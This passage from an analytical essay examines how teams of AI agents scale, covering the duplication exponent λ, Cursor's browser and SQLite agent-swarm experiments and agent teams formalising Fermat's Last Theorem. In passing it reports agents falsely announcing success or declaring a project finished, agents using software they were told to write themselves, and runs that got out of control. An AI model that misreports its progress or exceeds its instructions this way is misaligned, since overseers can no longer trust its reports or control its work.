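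But good organisation can't help much when a single agent already does almost everything right. Opus passed about 90% of the tests alone, so its teams could improve on that by at most about ten points. That limit depends on both the model and the task. A model that doesn't benefit from teammates when building a web application may still benefit from them in research mathematics. The two explanations disagree only about hard tasks, on which a strong model usually fails alone. On an equal budget, well-organised teams of strong models should add little on these tasks if the first explanation is right, and a lot if the second is. Park and colleagues come closest to testing this with their two games. Teams won clearly as long as each agent had enough moves, but the experiments used an older model and games with a reliable score.

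The spread of these results is itself a problem for forecasts about copied workers. On PlanCraft, a team performed worse than one agent, which would make the duplication exponent λ negative. On ARC-AGI-3, five agents that communicated did as well as 33 that did not. An estimate of λ from either experiment would describe one kind of task and one way of organising the work, but a laboratory with a million copies could choose which tasks to give them and how to organise them.

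## More agents or longer thinking by one agent

A manager who needs ten times as much thought on a question by Friday has to assign more people, because nobody can work four hundred hours in a week. A single copy of an AI model may be able to spend ten times as many tokens on the question and still finish by Friday, because it writes quickly and can run overnight. Instead of running a team of agents, the user can therefore give one agent the whole team's budget, an option that managers of people rarely have.

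The single agent remembers its own earlier reasoning, so it loses no information in messages between agents and has no results to merge. Its main disadvantages are that it takes longer and its working memory fills up. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) gives the example of five subtasks that don't depend on one another. An agent that does them in sequence starts the fifth with all the text from the other four still in its working memory, and that text takes up space and can confuse the model. With five agents, each would hold only the text from its own subtask. In 2025, models also handled very long texts too poorly for one agent to make good use of as many tokens in a single session as a team uses. Anthropic's multi-agent research tool scored 90.2% higher than a single agent on the company's own test, but it used 3.75 times as many tokens. Epoch AI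 thinks much of the benefit of such teams comes from the extra tokens.

### Ord's estimate of λ

The philosopher Toby Ord compared the two ways of using tokens in "Swarm Scaling", a short post from autumn 2026. According to Clark (2026), in *Import AI 475*, Ord treats agent teams as a new form of inference scaling, which means using more computing power to run a model rather than to train it. Ord found that a team of four agents needed about twice as many tokens in total as a single agent to reach the same performance, or about half as many per agent.

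These two numbers are enough to calculate the duplication exponent λ. Suppose one agent needs T tokens, and N agents that use t tokens each perform as well as one agent that uses N^λ × t. For Ord's team, N is 4 and t is T/2, so

$$4^{\lambda} \times \frac{T}{2} = T$$

This gives 4^λ = 2, so λ = 0.5. Ord's wider estimate is that using ten times as many agents helps as much as giving one agent 3 to 5 times as many tokens, which puts λ between about 0.5 and 0.7. The table shows what that range implies for larger teams if λ stays the same. In each cell, the first figure is for λ = 0.5 and the second is for λ = 0.7.

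| Agents | Equivalent increase in one agent's tokens | Total tokens for the same result | Time for the same result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | × 2 to 2.6 | × 2 to 1.5 | 50% to 38% |
| 10 | × 3.2 to 5 | × 3.2 to 2 | 32% to 20% |
| 100 | × 10 to 25 | × 10 to 4 | 10% to 4% |
| 1,000 | × 32 to 125 | × 32 to 8 | 3% to 0.8% |

Ord's range for λ falls inside the one economists have estimated for human researchers, and Clark concludes that agents get in one another's way about as much as people do. The similarity is a little misleading, because human teams lose output by taking on weaker recruits as they grow, while copies are all equally able. If λ is still about the same, copies probably lose more than people do to duplicated work and coordination. The two estimates also use different baselines, because economists compare a country's research output with its number of researchers, while Ord compares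 a team with one agent that works for longer.

Any such estimate depends on how the experimenter counts tokens and time. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (July 2026) compared one agent with its "ultra" setting, which runs four agents by default, on three benchmarks. It also tested teams of 16 on two of them. On all three, more agents reached better results in less time. OpenAI counted every agent's output tokens but only the lead agent's time, which it estimated by simulation.

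Counting output tokens also leaves out rereading, which was most of the extra cost when Vals AI's teams built web applications. Suppose an agent works for 100 steps and each step adds 10,000 tokens to its record. If it rereads the whole record at every step, it rereads about 50 million tokens in total. Four agents working for 50 steps each would together produce twice as much new text, as in Ord's result, but they would reread only about 49 million tokens because their records stay shorter. In this simple model, the team costs less than twice as much as the single agent. That saving can easily disappear, as it did for Vals AI's Opus teams, which reread four times as many tokens as single agents did.

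### Paying to save time

If a team needs twice the tokens for the same result, the main reason to use one, according to Ord, is speed. The four agents work at the same time and each has half as much to do, so in theory they finish in half the time. *Agents running in parallel get there faster*, a letter from the education company DeepLearning.AI, makes a similar case. It acknowledges that managers find it hard to divide a complex task, whether among people or agents, but argues that because tokens are cheap, using many more of them is worthwhile if the user doesn't have to wait longer.

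Each hour saved costs more as the team grows. If λ = 0.5 and one agent finishes a job in 16 hours for $100, four agents finish it in 8 hours for $200, so each hour saved costs $12.50. Sixteen agents take 4 hours and cost $400, so each additional hour saved costs $50. A hundred agents take 1.6 hours and cost $1,000, or $250 for each further hour saved.

The best team size depends on what the delay costs. If one agent would take T hours and cost C dollars, and each hour of waiting costs v dollars, the team that minimises the total of the two costs has

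$$N = \frac{\lambda}{1-\lambda} \times \frac{vT}{C}$$

agents. At λ = 0.5 the first fraction is 1, so the best number of agents is simply the cost of waiting for a single agent divided by that agent's bill. If each hour of delay costs $100, waiting 16 hours costs $1,600, and the best team for the $100 job has 16 agents. If nobody needs the result before next month, v is close to zero and one agent is best.

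Anthropic's fast mode is another alternative to a team, running a single agent up to 2.5 times as fast for twice the price. At λ = 0.5, a team needs about six agents and 2.5 times the tokens to match that speed, so the fast mode is cheaper. At λ = 0.7, four agents would be slightly faster than the fast mode and use about 1.5 times the tokens. Since the fast mode has only one speed, a customer who needs to go even faster would probably want a team of fast agents.

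### A billion agents

Naam agrees that more agents can solve many problems faster. But he argues that when agents are added to increase intelligence, which he defines as the ability to solve harder problems, the gains often shrink extremely quickly and may stop altogether. He ranks these diminishing returns among the strongest he has found in AI. He concludes that even a billion copies of today's models would be unlikely to make repeated breakthroughs on the hardest problems.

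As evidence, Naam compares the gains measured in experiments with the gains assumed in studies that predict an intelligence explosion. One of his charts runs to 100 agents, and the other extends the same curves to a billion. He sets the gain from one agent to ten equal to one unit on every curve, so the charts compare how quickly the curves flatten beyond ten agents. At 100 agents the experimental curves are far below the assumed ones, and at a billion the difference is several orders of magnitude.

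Another of his figures comes from OpenAI, where token use per researcher rose 124-fold while the number of experiments each researcher ran rose only 1.6-fold. If the tokens had been the only cause of the increase, the exponent would be about 0.1, much lower than Ord's. But experiments also need computing power, so a shortage of processors could have limited their number however well the agents worked together. Researchers also use tokens for tasks that don't lead to more experiments, such as analysing old ones.

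Naam admits that he has less experimental data than he would like, and that better ways of dividing problems among agents could change his conclusion. He proposes testing it with a natural experiment in data that Anthropic had recently released, and has published his predictions. Such a test can distinguish his view from Ord's only if it compares different numbers of agents running the same model. If the model improves while the teams grow, either change could explain better performance.

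Ord had hoped that λ for AI agents would be lower than 0.5 to 0.7, because a lower value would mean that added copies speed up AI research less, making an intelligence explosion less likely. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thinks the returns from adding agents could rise further as developers learn to make them coordinate.

### Measuring in points and measuring in tokens

Ord and Naam can both be right about the same experiment because they measure different things. Ord asks how many more tokens a single agent would need to match the team, while Naam asks how much better the team does on hard problems. To convert one measure into the other, we need to know how much a single agent gains from more tokens, and Ord has argued that it gains little. *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI scaling series*, a LessWrong post, summarises his earlier finding that performance rises only with the logarithm of the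 tokens spent.

Suppose a single agent's score rises by 10 points each time its tokens increase tenfold. At λ = 0.5, ten agents are equivalent to one agent with about 3.2 times the tokens, which adds 5 points. A hundred agents add 10 points and a billion add 45, if the test has that many points left to gain. In Naam's units, where the gain from one agent to ten is 1, the score gain is 2 at a hundred agents and 9 at a billion. If we plot the gain in equivalent tokens instead, scaled the same way, it is about 4 at a hundred agents and 14,600 at a billion. Two curves can therefore differ by several orders of magnitude because one plots score and the other plots tokens, even if both assume that agents work together equally well.

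OpenAI's results for GPT-5.6 Sol show how much the choice matters even for small teams. Four agents raised its score from 90.4% to 92.2% on BrowseComp, a test of finding facts online, from 88.8% to 91.9% on the command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, and from 71.2% to 74.3% on SEC-Bench Pro, a cybersecurity test. These gains of two or three points removed 19%, 28% and 11% of the failures. The gains could be very large when converted into tokens, because a single agent that already gets nine questions in ten right may need many times more tokens to gain two more points. If no amount of solo work could gain those points, Ord's method would give no value for λ.

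A small gain in score can also be worth a lot of money. The LessWrong post suggests that logarithmic returns may matter much less if there are thresholds, for example if a $100,000 query can solve an open research problem that a $100 query cannot. For a laboratory that needs one such solution, scores on easier problems are a poor guide to whether to buy more agents.

The size of the task can distort the comparison too. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* points out that an AI may use more tokens on a task just because the task is larger. It recommends measuring the AI's cost as a fraction of what a person would charge for the same task. If a team takes on a project ten times as large and uses ten times as many tokens, its returns have not fallen. Hard problems are often long, so a study that plots tokens against difficulty may count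 some of this extra work as diminishing returns.

Research needs both large amounts of ordinary work and occasional new ideas. Equivalent tokens are a reasonable measure of the ordinary work, such as running thousands of variations on a training method. Naam's measure seems better for new ideas, because a hundred agents that all lack an idea may never find it, however long they run. The forecasts he criticises mostly use one λ for both kinds of work.

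### The shape of the task

Using one λ for every team size is a separate assumption, and it can be badly wrong when some of a task's steps must wait for others. Suppose a task has 100 steps of equal length, arranged in ten layers of ten. The steps in a layer can all happen at once, but each layer can start only after the previous one is finished. Ten agents finish ten times as fast as one, so λ is 1 for teams of up to ten. Adding more agents beyond ten doesn't speed up the work, so λ is then 0. A researcher who tested only teams of up to ten would predict that a hundred agents would be a hundred times as fast as one, when they would be only ten times as fast.

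*Predictable Swarm Scaling* (Chai, 2026) simulates agents on more realistic tasks. Each task is a directed acyclic graph, a network in which arrows lead from each step to the steps that depend on it and never form a loop. A typical graph has 723 steps in 17 layers and imitates the search for a better way to train a model. It begins with a basic recipe, and almost every later step varies a recipe in the layer above. Some steps combine several earlier recipes. In a standard team, whenever an agent runs out of work, a coordinator gives a new agent a step that is ready.

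The simulation's settings already limit how much faster a team can work. Steps take 1 unit of time at the top and 10 at the bottom, so one chain through all 17 layers takes about 94 units. All the steps together take roughly 3,000 units, so no number of agents can finish the whole graph more than about 30 times as fast as one agent. The widest layer has around 90 steps, enough to keep dozens of agents busy, while the deepest has only three or four.

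Chai scores each run on coverage, the share of steps the agents finish, and on best score, the value of the best recipe they find. Extra agents raise coverage as long as there are steps ready to start. The best score depends more on depth, because good recipes build on one another. Near the top of the graph, about five variations in six improve on the recipe they started from, but in the deepest layer only about one in three does. The best recipe in a typical simulated graph lies 94% of the way down. A team can explore more branches on the way there, but it still has to complete the chain of steps that leads to the recipe.

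A laboratory can also use its budget to run several separate searches. In the simulation, some graphs are more promising than others from the start, and about one in six contains a recipe that scores at least 95% of the reference score. One full search has about a 17% chance of finding one, and ten independent searches have an 84% chance. A single agent that works ten times as long on an unpromising graph may never find such a recipe.

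Chai fitted the simulated graphs to two real searches, one for a way to train language models and one for image generators. The fitted graphs reproduce some features of those searches well, such as how often a step combines earlier results. But two searches are little evidence for a general law, and both aimed to improve AI models. The graph of a legal investigation or a proof could look very different. OpenAI's guide for developers recommends teams mainly for wide, shallow work, such as comparing several documents or checking several possible causes of a failure.

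Experiments with communicating agents partly support the distinction between coverage and the best score. Pal, Wang and Buehler compared agents that shared a simulated world with agents that worked alone. Downes (2026) reports in *SwarmWorld* that they found interaction helped most when the goal was to build and maintain a range of technologies, and less when it was to find "one record-setting object". In Park and colleagues' packing puzzle, however, the agents did find a better single program by building on one another's ideas.

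### Beyond the sizes used in training

The number of agents a model can use well may also depend on how its developer trained it. In *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, Tillman (2026) distinguishes models that stop improving when given more computing power per task than they used in training from models that keep improving, an ability he calls "compute extrapolation". Without this ability, a model trained to reason for up to 100,000 tokens gains nothing more from reasoning for a million. Tillman thinks early reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 lacked it, and that laboratories began to overcome the limit only in the past year, perhaps only in some fields.

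He describes the ability by a ceiling and a slope. Both are measured from a starting level of effort that covers 99% of the computing power used in training, so that a few unusually long tasks don't distort the result. The ceiling is the multiple of the starting level at which performance stops rising. The slope is the gain beyond the starting level divided by the gain the earlier trend predicts. If the trend predicts a rise from 60 to 70 points and the model reaches 64, the slope is 0.4.

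Tillman applies the idea to the number of agents as well as to the length of reasoning. A model trained only in teams of 16 might coordinate 16 copies well and 1,000 badly. The experiment would then show λ falling as the team grows, though better training could raise it. If a single agent's performance stops improving at 20 times its training effort, a laboratory with a larger budget has to use a team, even at a low λ. If longer reasoning keeps improving its performance, one agent remains cheaper whenever there is time to wait. Outsiders can seldom tell which case applies, because laboratories don't publish how much effort their models used per task in training.

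All this makes Naam's extension to a billion agents very uncertain, along with forecasts that assume a constant λ. The largest team in Zhan and colleagues' experiment had 1,024 agents, about a millionth of a billion. On the one program where they tried that many, each doubling of the team added about 2.4 percentage points up to 128 agents and 1.4 points after that. This result fits Naam's view that gains fade, but it comes from one program and one way of organising the agents. Better tools could also raise the parallelisation ceiling that Epoch AI describes, so today's limit may not apply to copies of a later model.

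Laboratories already run much larger teams than that. According to Davenport (2026), in *It's the Agents, Stupid!*, OpenAI used about 10,000 agents in September 2026 on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI solved it. That is good evidence that a very large team can do very hard work, but we can't estimate λ from it because nobody knows how long one agent would have needed. On Ord's range, 10,000 agents that each worked for a day would be worth one agent working for between 100 and 625 days. Matching a billion agents that each worked for a day would take one agent 87 years, even at the lower value of λ. Researchers who want to measure λ at that scale will have to compare large teams with somewhat smaller ones.

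## Building software with large agent teams

The most detailed public account of running hundreds of agents on one project comes from Cursor. The company sells AI coding tools that let customers run many agents at once, so it benefits if large teams look useful, and most of the figures on its experiments are its own. In 2026 it used such teams to build a web browser and then a database program, and it reorganised the teams between the two projects.

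### A browser built by 2,000 agents

In late 2025, Wilson Lin, an engineer at Cursor, first asked a single agent to build a browser. Lin writes in *Towards self-driving codebases* that the agent lost track of the job and kept announcing success. Newer models did better, but one agent would have taken far too long. Lin wanted to know whether ten times the computing power could produce ten times as much useful work.

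The first team had no leader. Its agents listed their tasks in a shared file, and each had to lock the file before editing it so that no two could claim the same task. Some held the lock too long or forgot to release it. Twenty agents did only as much work as one to three would have, which puts λ for that team between 0 and 0.37. Lin then tried a version without locks, but *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* describes a deeper problem. Agents of equal rank avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes.

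Giving the agents different jobs helped. In one version, a planner wrote the whole plan in advance, and the team could only go as fast as its slowest worker. In the next, a single lead agent planned, assigned, reviewed and merged everything. It had too much to do, and sometimes it stopped launching workers or declared the project finished. The version that ran for a week had a hierarchy of planners, with workers below them who each did one task on a private copy of the code. Lin had also tried a central inspector, but removed it because hundreds of workers were queuing for one agent's approval.

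Some of the delay came from an overloaded disk rather than from how the agents worked together. Hundreds of them were compiling the same large program (turning its code into a form the computer can run) on one machine. A later run divided the program into separate packages and was several times as fast.

In *Wilson Lin on FastRender*, Willison (2026) reports that about 2,000 agents were running at the peak, roughly 300 to a machine. They wrote over a million lines of code, but much of it was poor. Lin had let them submit small errors because, when every change had to be perfect, a single typo could stop the whole team while many agents rushed to fix it. In *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence*, the pseudonymous programmer embedding-shapes (2026) checked the last 100 changes and found no version that compiled cleanly. A week later, Lin showed Willison the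 browser loading GitHub, Wikipedia and CNN, a little slowly and with JavaScript switched off.

Software Improvement Group's *We analyzed the code of Cursor's AI-built browser FastRender* (2026) gave the code 1.3 stars out of 5 for maintainability, among the worst 5% of the systems the firm sees. The firm expects changes to take about four times as long as in a well-built program. It sells this kind of analysis, so it too has something to gain from the result. The article also cites an estimate that the project used 10 to 20 trillion tokens, which would have cost several million dollars at list prices.

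The critic then built a rival browser with one agent in three days, using 20,000 lines of code, compared with about 1.6 million for Cursor's. Willison (2026), in *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch*, found that it displayed his blog almost perfectly. The two projects had different goals, and a skilled programmer guided the single agent throughout, while nobody could steer Cursor's team once it had started. But for displaying an ordinary page, Cursor's 2,000 agents seem to have achieved very little more than one agent did.

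### How Cursor reorganised the team

In July Cursor tried again to write a new version of SQLite, a widely used database program, after the old team had struggled with the job. Lin describes the new organisation in *Agent swarms and the new model economics* as a tree of planners, which never write code, and workers, which never plan. The planner at the top holds the whole goal and splits it into parts, such as storing data and interpreting queries. It passes each part to another planner, which splits it again, until the pieces are small enough for one worker.

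Dividing the work this way reduces how much each agent has to hold in working memory. An agent working alone has to remember the overall goal, its place in the plan and the details of the current file at once, and Lin thinks this is why single agents drift on long jobs. Lin suspects that the saving in memory matters more than working in parallel. If so, splitting a job among several agents could help even if they worked one at a time.

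New agents also need to know what earlier ones learned. The agents keep a shared folder, the Field Guide, and the system gives its opening page to every agent when it starts. The agents decide what goes into the guide, but Cursor limits its length, so it can't keep growing as OS/360's shared documents did.

A version control system records and combines every change to the software. Cursor wrote its own because the standard one, Git, could not keep up. The browser team peaked at about 1,000 changes an hour, and the new system has handled about 1,000 a second. At high speeds, Cursor ran into failures that human teams rarely see, and it changed how the agents were organised to deal with each one.

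| What went wrong | What Cursor changed |
|---|---|
| Two planners unknowingly built the same thing in different ways | Planners settle design questions before delegating, and no two branches may decide the same one |
| Planners who knew about each other kept reversing each other's changes | Agents record decisions in shared documents, and an extra agent reconciles contradictions |
| Workers who edited the same lines overwrote each other or gave up | A neutral agent combines the two changes |
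| Popular files grew until everyone collided in them | Workers report such a file, and the system blocks changes to it while another agent splits it up |
| Agents avoided changing core code even when it was wrong | Any agent may change it if it leaves a comment explaining why |

The neutral agent does much the same job as the inspector Lin had removed from the browser team, but it steps in only when two changes conflict, so most work never waits for it. The last remedy relies on the compiler. When an agent changes core code, everything that depended on the old version stops compiling, and the agents responsible for those parts find the comment and adapt their own code.

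Cursor also varied its reviewing agents. Some saw everything a worker had done, some only the result and some only the codebase, while others ran on different models. No type caught every error, but they missed different ones, so together they caught more. The forecasting teams that mixed models improved for the same reason. Lin suspects that layered review improved quality a lot, but reports no run without it.

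### Old and new teams on the same job

Cursor gave both versions of the team SQLite's 835-page manual and withheld the original code, its tests and internet access. It measured quality with sqllogictest, a suite of millions of database queries with known answers, and did not tell the agents that the suite existed. Staff also read the code after each run to look for cheating.

The old and new teams used the same models for the same length of time. After four hours, the new teams answered between 73% and 85% of the queries correctly, compared with between 11% and 77% for the old teams. The new teams did better with every combination of models, and all the new teams later reached 100%.

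The two teams differed most with Grok 4.5. The old team made 68,000 changes in two hours, about 70 times as many as the new one, but it also produced more than 70,000 conflicts. A single file accounted for 7,771 of these conflicts and involved 1,173 agents. Cursor had to pause the run. The new team did better with far fewer changes, scoring 80% and producing fewer than 1,000 conflicts in four hours.

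The new team's costs in the table below come from *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding* in The Decoder. Composer 2.5 is Cursor's own low-priced model.

| Planners | Workers | Cost | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | Composer 2.5 | $1,339 | 100% |
| Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.5 | $1,928 | 100% |
| Fable 5 | Composer 2.5 | $2,234 | 100% |
| Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 | $5,153 | informal grading only |
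| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | $10,565 | 100% |
| Fable 5 | Fable 5 | $20,057 | informal grading only |

Lin concludes that only a few moments in a large project need the best model, and that cheap workers can follow a good plan. In the cheapest run, the workers used most of the tokens but cost only $411. The GPT-5.5 team cost more than the cheapest team mainly because its agents did more work. It used 14.7 billion tokens, 5.7 times the cheapest team's 2.6 billion, at only about 1.4 times the average price per token. A better planner didn't guarantee a saving. Fable 5 planned for slightly less money than Opus 4.8, but its workers then needed several times as many tokens.

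The new organisation also produced shorter programs. With Fable 5 planning, both teams eventually passed every test, but the old team wrote 64,305 lines of engine code and the new team wrote 9,908. These counts omit much of the code. The program Cursor published, from the run with Opus 4.8 in both roles, has about 200,000 lines in total, according to *Cursor Rewrites SQLite* (2026).

That commentary also notes that the test suite doesn't cover, among other things, recovery from crashes or several programs using one database at the same time, so a perfect score doesn't make the program a replacement for SQLite. The job was unusually well defined, and the models had very probably seen SQLite's code in training, even though Cursor withheld it during the test. Cursor also chose a task on which the old team was known to do badly. It had wanted to test GPT-5.6 Sol, but used GPT-5.5 instead because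 Sol's runs got out of control and there was no time to adjust the instructions. The new organisation may therefore suit some models much better than others.

Even so, the large gap between the two Grok teams is hard to explain without the change in organisation. The model, the task and the hours were the same, but the old team spent its effort on collisions. Lin doesn't give the number of agents in each run, so part of the gain may have come from using fewer of them. Either way, much of the coordination overhead came from how Cursor had arranged the work, and six months of redesign removed it. Human firms also reduce coordination overhead by reorganising, and Lin compares the tree to the economist Ronald Coase's account of why firms have tiers. But Cursor could repeat a project with the same agents and no memory of the first attempt, which a firm can't do with its staff. That makes it much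 easier to find out which arrangement works, so an estimate of λ from any one team may soon be out of date, even if the model never changes.

### The people who direct the agents

Once a browser run had started, people could stop it but not change its instructions, so any gap in them remained until the next run. Lin's team told the agents to implement the web's technical standards, and the agents spent time on features that few pages use. The team also forgot to say which existing software the agents could borrow, so they borrowed parts they were supposed to write. Lin now expects the scarce resource in software to be "the right description of intent".

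Other people had already written that description for SQLite over many years. An existing program can serve the same purpose. The Decoder reports that 64 copies of an early version of Fable 5 did most of the work of translating Bun, a tool for running JavaScript, into another programming language. The job took 11 days and cost roughly $165,000, and the new code ran to over a million lines.

Most projects have no such manual. *One engineer, 50 agents* (Doerrfeld, 2026) reports that an engineer at Amazon's Kiro, which makes a rival coding tool, may have as many as 50 agents running. Much of the engineer's job is now splitting up the work so that the agents don't interfere with each other. Somebody may also have to read the agents' work. *There's no such thing as a small software team anymore* (Gold, 2026) estimates that a small team used to propose about ten changes on a busy day and might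 now propose a hundred. At 15 minutes per change, reviewing them would take 25 hours instead of two and a half.

In *Agentic Code Review*, Osmani (2026) argues that review used to keep up because an experienced engineer could read code faster than a junior could write it. Agents now write code faster than experienced engineers can read it, although Osmani also uses agents to sort incoming changes. Sometimes the first limit is tooling rather than people. In *The Gaps Agent-Scale Engineering Just Exposed*, Lee (2026) notes that Anthropic merged about 2,500 changes a day in May 2026 and more than 30,000 in September. Anthropic found that version control was its biggest development bottleneck and replaced the system with its own, as Cursor had done.

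### The Novelty Bottleneck

Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, turns this into a mathematical model. A task consists of E decisions. A share ν (nu) of them are novel, meaning that the agent can't guess what the person wants. Human effort is then

$$H = (\nu + c_v + c_c + c_d)\,E$$

where the three c terms are the effort per decision of checking the output, correcting mistakes and dividing up the task. Better agents shrink the bracket, but a task twice as large still takes twice the human effort.

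In Liang's simulations, a task with 30% novel decisions takes 0.84 units of human effort per decision with an ordinary agent. By the simulation's rules, about 0.30 of that is spent specifying what to build, 0.05 checking and 0.49 correcting. A much better agent lowers the total to 0.36, but specifying still takes 0.30. Specifying therefore becomes most of the human work as agents improve, much as Lin found.

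The model also covers n people who each direct agents. The time they need is

$$T(n) = \frac{cE}{n} + \beta n + \gamma\tau n$$

Here c is the human work per decision, β the cost of coordinating with each other person, τ (tau) how much faster agents make each person, and γ (gamma) the cost of fitting everyone's output together. Adding people shortens the first term and lengthens the other two. The fastest team has

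$$n^* = \sqrt{\frac{cE}{\beta + \gamma\tau}}$$

people. For a task of 5,000 decisions, Liang's figures give 100 people without AI and 18 with agents that make each person ten times as fast. The time falls from 100 units to 55.

The tenfold fall in human work per decision would by itself cut the best team size from 100 people to 32, and the extra output to integrate cuts it further to 18. This prediction assumes that the project stays the same size. If cheaper software led the organisation to attempt projects 30 times as large, the best team would have 100 people again. Liang chose these values to illustrate the model and did not measure them in real teams.

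The assumption that people must inspect a fixed share of the output fits Cursor's experience worst. For SQLite, the compiler and the test suite did most of the checking, and Liang accepts that automatic checks can remove the effort of inspection. But the checks on SQLite didn't cover crash recovery, so anyone who wanted to sell the program would still have to inspect that part or write tests for it.

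Liang also assumes that decisions are independent, and that each is either novel or routine. But in Cursor's tree, a planner settles a design question once for all the workers below it, and one human instruction can do the same. Liang replies that this may save a lot of effort, but that the effort will still grow almost in proportion to the task. Another problem is that the browser agents guessed when their instructions didn't mention outside software, instead of waiting for a person to decide. Human effort looked low during the run, but Lin later had to rewrite the instructions and start again.

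The model also assumes that people know what they want from the start. Lin didn't, and changed the instructions while learning how to build a browser. Liang thinks such cases strengthen the argument, because people then have to keep reacting to results. Liang considers the last assumption, that agents don't learn during a task, the most likely to fail. If the share of novel decisions fell steadily as the work went on, specifying a task a thousand times as large might take only a few times the effort. The Field Guide is a small step in that direction, since later agents start with what earlier ones discovered, but Lin gives no measurements of its effect.

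Cursor's experiments can't test the prediction about team size, because Cursor didn't compare human teams of different sizes directing the same agents. They suggest, however, that γ can change. In Liang's example, if agents that merge one another's work eliminated the time spent on integration, the best human team would grow from 18 people to 32, and the job would take 32 units of time instead of 55.

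## Checking mathematical proofs with dozens of agents

The tests for Cursor's database program covered only part of what a database has to do, whereas a computer can check every step of a mathematical proof once it has been formalised, or rewritten in a language such as Lean. Formalisation takes a lot of labour, because a proof written for people skips whatever experts find obvious and relies on earlier results that may not have been formalised yet. People had been formalising proofs for years before AI agents started, so this work is the closest thing available to a like-for-like comparison between the two.

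### The human record

The odd order theorem concerns groups, the structures that mathematicians use to describe symmetry, and its 1963 proof runs to 255 pages. A team of 15 led by Georges Gonthier of Microsoft Research took six years to formalise it, finishing in 2012. The Kepler conjecture holds that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than a greengrocer's pile of oranges. Thomas Hales proved it in 1998 with the help of long computer calculations, but after years of work the referees were only 99% certain that the proof was correct. Hales began to formalise the proof in 2003, expecting it to take about 20 person-years, and finished in 2014 with 21 co-authors.

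According to Fermat's Last Theorem, no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any n above 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London leads a human project to formalise a modern version, with funding from October 2024 to September 2029. Its goal by then is a partial proof that assumes some deep results from the 1980s.

| Project | Workers | Time | Source material |
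|---|---|---|---|
| Odd order theorem, 2012 | 15 people | 6 years | 255 pages |
| Kepler conjecture, 2014 | 22 people | 11 years | about 250 pages, plus calculations |
| Odd order theorem and three others, Tsinghua University, 2026 | AI agents, with people settling doubtful points | 7 months | 1,037 pages |
| Fermat's Last Theorem, Anthropic, August 2026 | dozens of agents, one researcher | 11 days | 129 pages, plus the results they rely on |
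| Fermat's Last Theorem again, Anthropic, 2026 | 1,000 agents | 28.7 hours | the same theorem, with a head start |
| Classification of finite simple groups, Axiom Math, October 2026 | dozens of agents, 31 credited people | 24 days | about 15,000 pages |

Because the agents started later, they could draw on more human work. They could use Mathlib, a large library of formal mathematics written by people, and 106 files in Anthropic's first proof are adapted from Buzzard's project and another human project. Buzzard's team writes general results that other people can read and reuse, whereas the agents proved several famous theorems only in the special cases that the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem needs, and published 13 million lines of Lean without comments. When Anthropic moved the proof to a newer version of Lean, 26% of the proof files changed. Buzzard nevertheless considers such proofs "robust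 enough to be built upon".

### How the agents divided up Fermat's Last Theorem

The first attempts failed. Anthropic reports that the agents soon lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform that Anthropic researcher Tianyi Peng had built with colleagues at Columbia University. Prove2Me keeps a graph that links each statement to the smaller statements it depends on. An agent that can't prove a statement directly can split it into parts and prove that the parts imply it. Other agents then query the graph for parts that are ready to work on, and write each proof in a separate file.

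This works because mathematical statements are exact. An agent that uses a lemma (a smaller result on the way to a theorem) needs to know what the lemma states but not how to prove it, so it can use the lemma before a proof exists. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* reports that on the ninth day, all sixteen steps of one argument were in place while a result they depended on was still unproved. Two of the deepest parts of the proof stayed unfinished until the last evening, when an agent proved the final open statement and everything that depended on it was complete within seconds.

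In a formal proof, only the splitting into smaller parts has to go in order, from the top down. Agents therefore don't have to prove the steps of a long argument one after another, and they avoid the false starts that Mieczkowski and colleagues saw in programming teams.

Peng did little beyond sending occasional instructions about priorities, such as "push [the] Mazur [theorem] to be done soon". The only mathematics people wrote was the one-line statement of the goal. The agents ran on an internal model with no public price, but they wrote about six billion tokens, which would cost $240,000 at the list price of Claude Fable 5.2, excluding the tokens they read.

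Working in isolation also led to a lot of duplication. About two in five of the theorem statements in the proof files repeat a statement from another file word for word, and one basic lemma appears in more than 300 files. Much of this duplication may have taken little extra work, since text is easy to copy, but it made the proof longer and slower to check.

### What a proof checker catches

Lean automatically rejects faulty proofs, so other agents can't build on them. But it doesn't catch badly chosen statements, and an agent can waste days trying to prove a lemma that is false as written.

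The agents therefore usually reviewed each statement before working on it. On the last morning, one agent approved a false lemma, and another found a counterexample by computing a case that the first had only argued about. Both were copies of the same model, which suggests that copies can catch one another's mistakes if they check in different ways. But Claude chose most of the excerpts Anthropic published, so we can't tell from them how often every reviewer missed an error. Such an error would have wasted the team's time without making the final theorem wrong.

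Prove2Me checks each proof separately against the statements it uses, so it could in principle accept two proofs that each rely on the other. The team therefore recompiled all 29,511 theorems outside the platform, built them as a single project and ran two independent checking tools. A full build takes just under six hours on 96 processor cores. For comparison, several mathematicians had been checking the first version of Wiles's proof for two months when one of them exposed a serious gap, which Wiles needed about a year to repair.

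An intelligence agency that received 29,511 assessments from AI analysts could not compile them overnight to find the wrong ones.

### What a larger team added

Much of the difference between people and agents in the table comes from how fast each agent works rather than from the size of the team. If 50 agents ran for the whole 11 days, they worked for 13,200 hours, about what seven full-time employees work in a year. Gonthier's 15 people had up to 90 person-years, though for a different theorem. The agents also worked faster than they had predicted, finishing in two hours and sixteen minutes a step that they had estimated would take weeks.

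Anthropic's second attempt is more informative about team size. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes how one lead agent and 999 helpers proved the theorem again in 28.7 hours, about nine times as fast as the first team. They used a third as many output tokens and wrote a proof a seventh as long. Nobody steered them, and instead of Prove2Me they had general tools, including a shared database where they claimed tasks and left notes.

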